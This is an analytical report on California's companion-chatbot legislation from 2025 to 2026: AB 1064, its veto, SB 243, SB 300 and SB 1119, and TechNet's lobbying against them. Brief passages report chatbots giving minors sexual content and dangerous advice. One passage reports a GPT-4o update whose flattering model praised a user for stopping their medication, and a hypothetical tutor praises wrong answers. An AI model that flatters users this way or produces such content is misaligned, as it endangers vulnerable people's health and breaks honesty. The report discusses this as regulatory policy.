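That would still not have banned chatbots. The coalition said there was "no way to separate" a chatbot from its underlying model, but memory is a product feature that an operator can turn off for minors without building a new model. Unprompted emotional questions are harder to prevent reliably, since a model may produce them without being instructed to. On the most natural reading of the bill, minors could have kept a general-purpose chatbot that did not remember them between sessions. The coalition's warning was more accurate for personalised chatbots than for general-purpose AI.

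### A homework tutor that asks how you feel

An AI tutor might remember that a pupil finds fractions hard and prefers football examples. It might also ask how the pupil is feeling before each lesson and follow up on last week's argument with a friend. This tutor would probably meet every part of the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. Its maker could try to claim the exclusion for research or technical assistance, but the conversations about friends make it hard to argue that the tutor is designed *solely* for that purpose.

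The maker would then have to consider the six behaviours. Limiting the tutor to schoolwork would greatly reduce the risk of sexual exchanges or encouragement to break the law. Daily reminders to practise would not breach the engagement clause unless they overrode a safeguard.

The questions about feelings create more difficulty. If the pupil says they feel hopeless, the tutor might suggest exercises for managing anxiety, which could count as offering therapy without supervision. If the pupil says they want to hurt themselves, a poor response could encourage them to do so. The tutor might also praise a wrong answer to keep the pupil motivated, which comes close to putting validation ahead of accuracy.

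The maker can avoid meeting the definition, however, by having the tutor ask only about schoolwork. The tutor can keep its memory, and the pupil still gets lessons suited to them. Bauer-Kahan told Axios (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025) that her bill would still have allowed educational tools, and she was probably right about most tutors. The industry groups were right that a tutor designed to respond to a child's emotions would carry a serious legal risk, but supporters considered that risk appropriate.

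### The case for signing

Common Sense Media argued that existing products were dangerous. In its letter to legislators, it said its own tests had easily drawn sexual content and dangerous advice from Meta AI, Character.AI and other chatbots. About a third of teenagers who used AI companions reported bad experiences, such as discomfort with a chatbot's behaviour. In *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), the group linked at least three teenage suicides to conversations with AI and said that nearly 70 organisations wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Its chief executive, James Steyer, called the bill "pro-kid and pro-tech".

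Assembly staff also cited evidence that general-purpose chatbots could give harmful replies. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o after four days because the model had become too flattering. One user reported telling the model that they had stopped taking their medication, and it replied that it was proud of them. That reply is close to what the bill's fifth item was meant to prevent, and it illustrates the item better than the question about Santa does.

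California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his support for AB 1064 on 12 September. He said the state could not wait for AI companies to put children's well-being before profits, according to a statement on the same page as his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). He had recently warned 12 large AI companies about their legal duties to children. Bonta would have enforced the bill, so his support suggests he thought its terms were workable, although he did not answer the coalition's argument about compliance.

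Common Sense Media did not really answer it either. In its fact sheet, the group said that operators could offer companion chatbots to minors if they had "guardrails to protect against harm". The bill's standard was stricter, because a chatbot with guardrails could still be foreseeably capable of harm. The group's advice to families also went further than the bill. In a press release on 26 September, Common Sense Media (2025) repeated its recommendation that nobody under 18 use AI for companionship. The group, which sponsored the bill, would therefore not have seen the loss of companion features for minors as much of a drawback.

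### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought its broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. This was also the industry's central claim. The legislature had finished preparing the bill for him four days before the veto request was written, and CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) had already described it on 9 September as effectively prohibiting any chatbot that children might access.

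Newsom and the coalition also raised similar concerns about education. The coalition had written that the bill would make teachers less able to show students how to use AI. Newsom wrote that adolescents needed to learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping them from using it.

The governor adopted only part of the coalition's argument and stated it more cautiously. He said the bill might lead to a ban, while the coalition said it effectively was one. His veto message did not mention the First Amendment, age verification, private lawsuits or the cost to the state. He strongly supported Bauer-Kahan's goal and called the interactions she wanted to prevent "abhorrent".

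Newsom did not explain how the bill would produce a total ban, or consider whether operators could give minors a chatbot without companion features. He pointed to SB 243 as already protecting younger users, but its protections are narrower. For known minors, SB 243 covers sexually explicit images and chatbots telling them to engage in sexual conduct, while AB 1064 would also have covered erotic conversations.

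The coalition had asked for a veto so that the legislature could refine the bill in the next session. Newsom promised to work with legislators on a 2026 bill that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely. He did not say which parts of AB 1064 he would accept. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios that supporters needed to understand the governor's concerns better. Newsom's office did not respond to Axios's questions.

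### TechNet's statement on the veto

TechNet welcomed the veto and, as in its opposition to the bill, stressed what young people might lose. Boykin said AB 1064 put at risk the AI tools that students learn with, "potentially life-saving medical treatments," and crisis-response technology. He also said the bill would not achieve its objectives, but gave no reason.

The claim about learning tools has some basis, as the tutor example shows, but the claim about medical treatments has very little. The final bill would have covered products for diagnosis, drug development or medical devices only if they were also companion chatbots available to children. Earlier versions would have restricted AI that assessed children's emotions or used their biometric data, which could have affected some medical products, but Bauer-Kahan removed those clauses more than a month before the veto. TechNet may have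 been thinking of therapy chatbots, which the bill would have allowed under a professional's direct supervision.

TechNet's objection about crisis response is harder to judge. AB 1064 did not stop a chatbot from directing a suicidal teenager to a hotline, and it prohibited chatbots that might discourage a child from getting help. But a companion chatbot that tried to counsel the teenager without professional supervision could have been offering therapy unlawfully. Teenagers might also have lost crisis referrals if operators had stopped serving minors altogether. TechNet did not say whether it meant either possibility, and without that explanation its statement made the bill sound much broader than it was.

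## How TechNet lobbied, what influence can be shown, and what followed in 2026

TechNet's statement on the veto came at the end of a campaign that began in April 2025 or earlier. The association used coalition letters, testimony, advertisements and registered lobbyists.

### Letters and testimony

TechNet sent its letters to committees that were about to hear a bill, or to the governor once it had passed. Staff quoted them in the committee analyses, so legislators could read TechNet's case without seeing the letters. Boykin's testimony on SB 243 reached fewer people, but he made the case to the Assembly Judiciary Committee in person.

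StateScoop's October article *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* connects a TechNet letter to the wrong bill. It describes a July letter in which TechNet opposed AB 1064, objecting to the definition of a companion chatbot and the cost of annual reports. Three months earlier, StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025) had described the same letter in almost the same words, but correctly identified it as a letter against SB 243. The October article also names Padilla as the author of AB 1064 and lists SB 243's three-hour reminders among that bill's requirements, so the reporter seems to have mixed up the two bills.

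### Advertisements and registered lobbying

By late September 2025, TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on over a dozen Facebook and Instagram ads against AB 1064, according to Lima-Strong, who searched Meta's library of political ads. In the ads, TechNet warned that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation and leave teachers unable to prepare students for the future.

The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. Just over two dozen targeted AB 1064, and dozens more attacked a different bill by Bauer-Kahan. If the ads all cost about the same, the network spent around $14,000 on AB 1064, not much more than TechNet did. Both sums are small for a state of nearly 40 million people, though either group may also have advertised outside Meta's platforms.

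TechNet spent far more on lobbying the legislature. Lima-Strong took these totals from state filings for the first half of 2025:

| Group | Side on AB 1064 | Lobbying, January to June 2025, all bills |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Opposed | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Opposed | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Sponsor | Over $94,000 |
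| Tech Oversight California | Supported | $1,500 |

The four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two advocacy groups. All four worked on many other technology bills, and the totals don't show how much was spent on companion chatbots. The totals end in June, before the final amendments, the floor votes and the veto request. Lima-Strong thought lobbying had probably peaked in the third quarter, but those filings were not yet public.

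### What the companies spent themselves

Some large technology companies also lobbied directly. Google spent more than $3 million and Meta nearly $5 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). Both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, and both listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on. These totals also cover all bills, but 3% of them would be more than TechNet spent on all its lobbying in the first half of the year.

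Bauer-Kahan told a conference in February 2026 that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists to fight her in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal found this hard to verify but thought the companies' filings lent her claim some support. She had also complained to Lima-Strong in September about opponents hiring lobbyists at the last minute, so there probably was some late hiring. The $1 million figure is still only her claim, and it concerns the companies rather than TechNet. She also said the hiring had kept AB 1064 from reaching the governor's desk, but the bill did reach Newsom, who vetoed it.

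Common Sense Media's phrase "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" fits Google's and Meta's annual totals, but not any known figure for AB 1064 alone.

### How much the lobbying changed

The amendments are the best evidence that industry lobbying worked. In the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), staff wrote that the Senate had removed several provisions "that raised opposition concerns". TechNet made a similar claim about SB 243 in a 2026 letter, writing that legislators had removed the third-party audits after "industry engagement" had shown how burdensome they would be.

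TechNet had an interest in saying so, because it was trying to keep audits out of another bill. But the timing is consistent with its claim. The coalition TechNet led objected to the audits in July 2025, and the Assembly removed them in September. CCIA, not TechNet, led the coalition against AB 1064. Of all the changes made in 2025, the removal of the audits is the one TechNet most plausibly helped bring about.

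SB 243's last amendments may have been what Newsom wanted in return for his signature. Two people briefed on the private talks told Lima-Strong that Padilla's side had consulted the governor's office on the amendments, and Padilla said he had worked "very collaboratively" with it. TechNet could have persuaded Newsom's staff, or they could have reached the same view on their own. The office declined to comment on either bill.

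In his veto message on AB 1064, Newsom repeated the industry's main argument, as Lima-Strong noted, but TechNet was one of many groups making it. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress had made it in a *Times of San Diego* op-ed that circulated in the legislature before the votes, and the American Innovators Network had made it in ads about classrooms. The year before, Newsom had also vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill that technology companies opposed, so he may have needed little persuading.

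Newsom was also hearing the case for regulation. His wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, appeared on a panel with Bauer-Kahan in August 2025 and called regulation to protect children online "essential". Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told StateScoop that the governor had been under "tremendous pressure from the tech lobby", but did not say who had applied it or how.

SB 243 is the clearest evidence against overstating TechNet's influence. Newsom signed it with the broad definition and the private right of action intact, while TechNet was still criticising it. CalMatters (2025) counted the chatbot bills among several technology proposals that legislators weakened or dropped that year amid aggressive lobbying by companies. The industry as a whole very probably weakened both bills, but apart from the audits, little in the record distinguishes TechNet's influence from everyone else's.

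### SB 300 and the request to wait

In January 2026 Padilla proposed, in SB 300, to strengthen SB 243's protections for minors against sexual content. The bill would have required operators to prevent such content, rather than take reasonable measures against it. It would also have covered all sexually explicit material, not only images, and prohibited chatbots from "facilitating the exchange" of it.

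TechNet led the opposition, with the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA as co-signatories. TechNet's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a letter dated 9 January, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to let SB 243 take effect before changing it. TechNet saw "no clear gaps" in the law, which was then nine days old. It also argued that combining a duty to prevent with private lawsuits would amount to strict liability, meaning that an operator could be liable however careful it had been.

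SB 243, however, did not cover written sexual material unless the chatbot directly told a minor to engage in sexual conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

TechNet's argument about strict liability was better, because SB 300, like AB 1064, made no allowance for an operator whose good safeguards had failed. TechNet went too far only in suggesting that a single lapse could make an operator liable, since SB 243 requires people to have suffered an injury before they can sue. In a press release, Senator Steve Padilla replied that it was not good enough for companies to say they had made reasonable efforts.

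The Senate passed SB 300 by 38–0 on 26 January, and an Assembly committee approved it 12–1 on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026). It never reached a final vote. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records that Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file on 30 August.

TechNet's letter probably had little to do with that. The next day the Assembly passed another Padilla bill, SB 1119, which deleted the clause that SB 300 would have rewritten. But SB 1119 does use the standard TechNet had defended, requiring "reasonable measures" rather than outright prevention.

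### From a ballot measure to SB 1119

SB 1119 grew out of an unusual alliance between OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064. Early in 2026 the two proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Child-safety and civil society groups objected to its contents and to how the two had drafted it. One of them, Children Now, said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI put it on hold.

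Padilla then used the measure's framework for SB 1119, as did Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks for a parallel bill, AB 2023. The Assembly passed AB 2023 by 66–8 on 26 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Common Sense Media supported both bills, and James Steyer said in the group's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026) that the bills "go after the design" of chatbots.

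CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) shows that Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file on 30 August. The bill's authors, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, were by then coauthors of SB 1119, so this was not a defeat for them. The Assembly passed SB 1119 the next day, and the Senate accepted the changes 39–0. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

The business groups were less hostile to SB 1119 than they had been to AB 1064. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter, five groups asked for changes but welcomed the bill's "general approach" of letting young people use AI with protections. They also wrote of the need to "prepare our youth for a future" with AI, which closely follows Newsom's veto message.

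TechNet did not sign that letter, or the one on AB 2023 that the same five groups sent in June. It wrote separately on SB 1119 and took the position "oppose unless amended", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). TechNet's position on AB 2023 is not known.

### What TechNet asked for and what it got

TechNet's letter on SB 1119 made four main complaints:

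- The bill duplicated SB 243. Operators would have had two sets of notices for minors, two crisis protocols and two legal standards for sexual content.
- It brought back third-party audits.
- Its fixed limits on use made no distinction between a companion app and a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school.
- It added another private right of action, with punitive damages, to the one in SB 243.

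The table compares the version that the committee considered on 1 July with the signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Subject | July hearing | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | Covered, using SB 243's definition | Same |
| SB 243's duties towards known minors | Kept alongside the new ones | Deleted |
| Crisis protocols | One in each law | Same |
| Third-party audits | Every year | First by 2029, then usually every two years; smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
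| Audit reports | All sent to the Attorney General, who could share them with researchers | Summary sent to the Attorney General, who can request the full report for cause |
| Default time limits | One hour per session, two hours per day | Same |
| Push notifications | Off at certain hours by default | Off at all hours by default |
| Private lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Punitive damages no longer listed; emotional harm must be serious |

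The deletion of SB 243's duties towards minors is the best evidence in either year of TechNet's own influence. Committee staff summarised TechNet's complaint that the two laws overlapped and, in the next sentence, suggested that Padilla align them. The signed bill then removed most of the duplication. The Chamber of Commerce had mentioned the overlap in April, but only TechNet's letter set out the conflicts clause by clause. Padilla may also have wanted to tidy up his own legislation.

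The deletion seems to have left a six-month gap. SB 1119 sets no special date for removing the old duties, so they should end on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect, but the duties that replace them start on 1 July 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, operators will have no specific duty during that time to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, or guard against sexually explicit images. TechNet had asked the legislature to harmonise the laws, but it had not asked for these protections to be suspended.

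Other groups deserve at least as much credit as TechNet for the remaining concessions. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer Kahan) Companion Chatbots* (2026) suggested letting the Attorney General request audit material during investigations, which is close to the final rule. Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill, recommended audits every two years. The American Innovators Network complained about the cost to startups, and the law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032.

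TechNet lost on the time limits, and its example of the 17-year-old shows why they mattered to it. Because only a parent can change the default settings, a 17-year-old whose account is not linked to a parent's will get at most two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots, even if they use them only for chemistry.

### What returned from AB 1064

Much of AB 1064's list of harmful behaviours is now law. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or others, use drugs or alcohol, or develop disordered eating. Chatbots also must not discourage a child from seeking help. Where AB 1064 had a clause on validating a user's beliefs, SB 1119 targets excessive praise and flattery.

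SB 1119 differs from AB 1064 mainly in its legal standard. It replaces the "foreseeably capable" test with a defense for operators who can show that their measures were reasonable. This addresses both the industry's strongest objection to AB 1064 and Newsom's stated reason for vetoing it.

Some of the new rules in SB 1119 are stricter than those in AB 1064. AB 1064 would have allowed a chatbot to offer therapy under a professional's supervision, while SB 1119 targets any attempt to diagnose or treat a child unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. SB 1119 also covers simulated romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Two children's groups had asked Padilla to borrow from a New York bill based on AB 1064, and committee staff had suggested the same.

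SB 1119 would allow a homework tutor that remembers a pupil's preferences and asks about their feelings. The tutor could keep the pupil's educational settings, but by default it could not bring up an argument the pupil had with a friend last week. Its maker would also have to take care that questions about feelings did not encourage the pupil to depend on it.

The penalties are lower than AB 1064's $25,000 per violation, but they apply per affected child. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a single negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could cost an operator $5 million.

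When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets operators either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Operators must try to notify a parent if they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. This duty to alert parents is weaker than some coverage suggests. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, wrote that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

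### Where OpenAI and TechNet differed

OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", as Lecher reported. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI in October 2025, had opposed the bill unless Padilla amended it. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, so the company had its own reasons to support it publicly.

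TechNet and OpenAI may have been judging different versions of the bill. TechNet's letter predates the final amendments, and even in July it cited a 24-hour deadline for alerting parents when the bill said 12 hours. TechNet may have softened its position once Padilla had addressed some of its complaints. But OpenAI had already split from TechNet's general approach by proposing the ballot measure, which included audits, and TechNet was still arguing against mandatory audits months later.

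McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, that technology companies were trying to write states' safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products.
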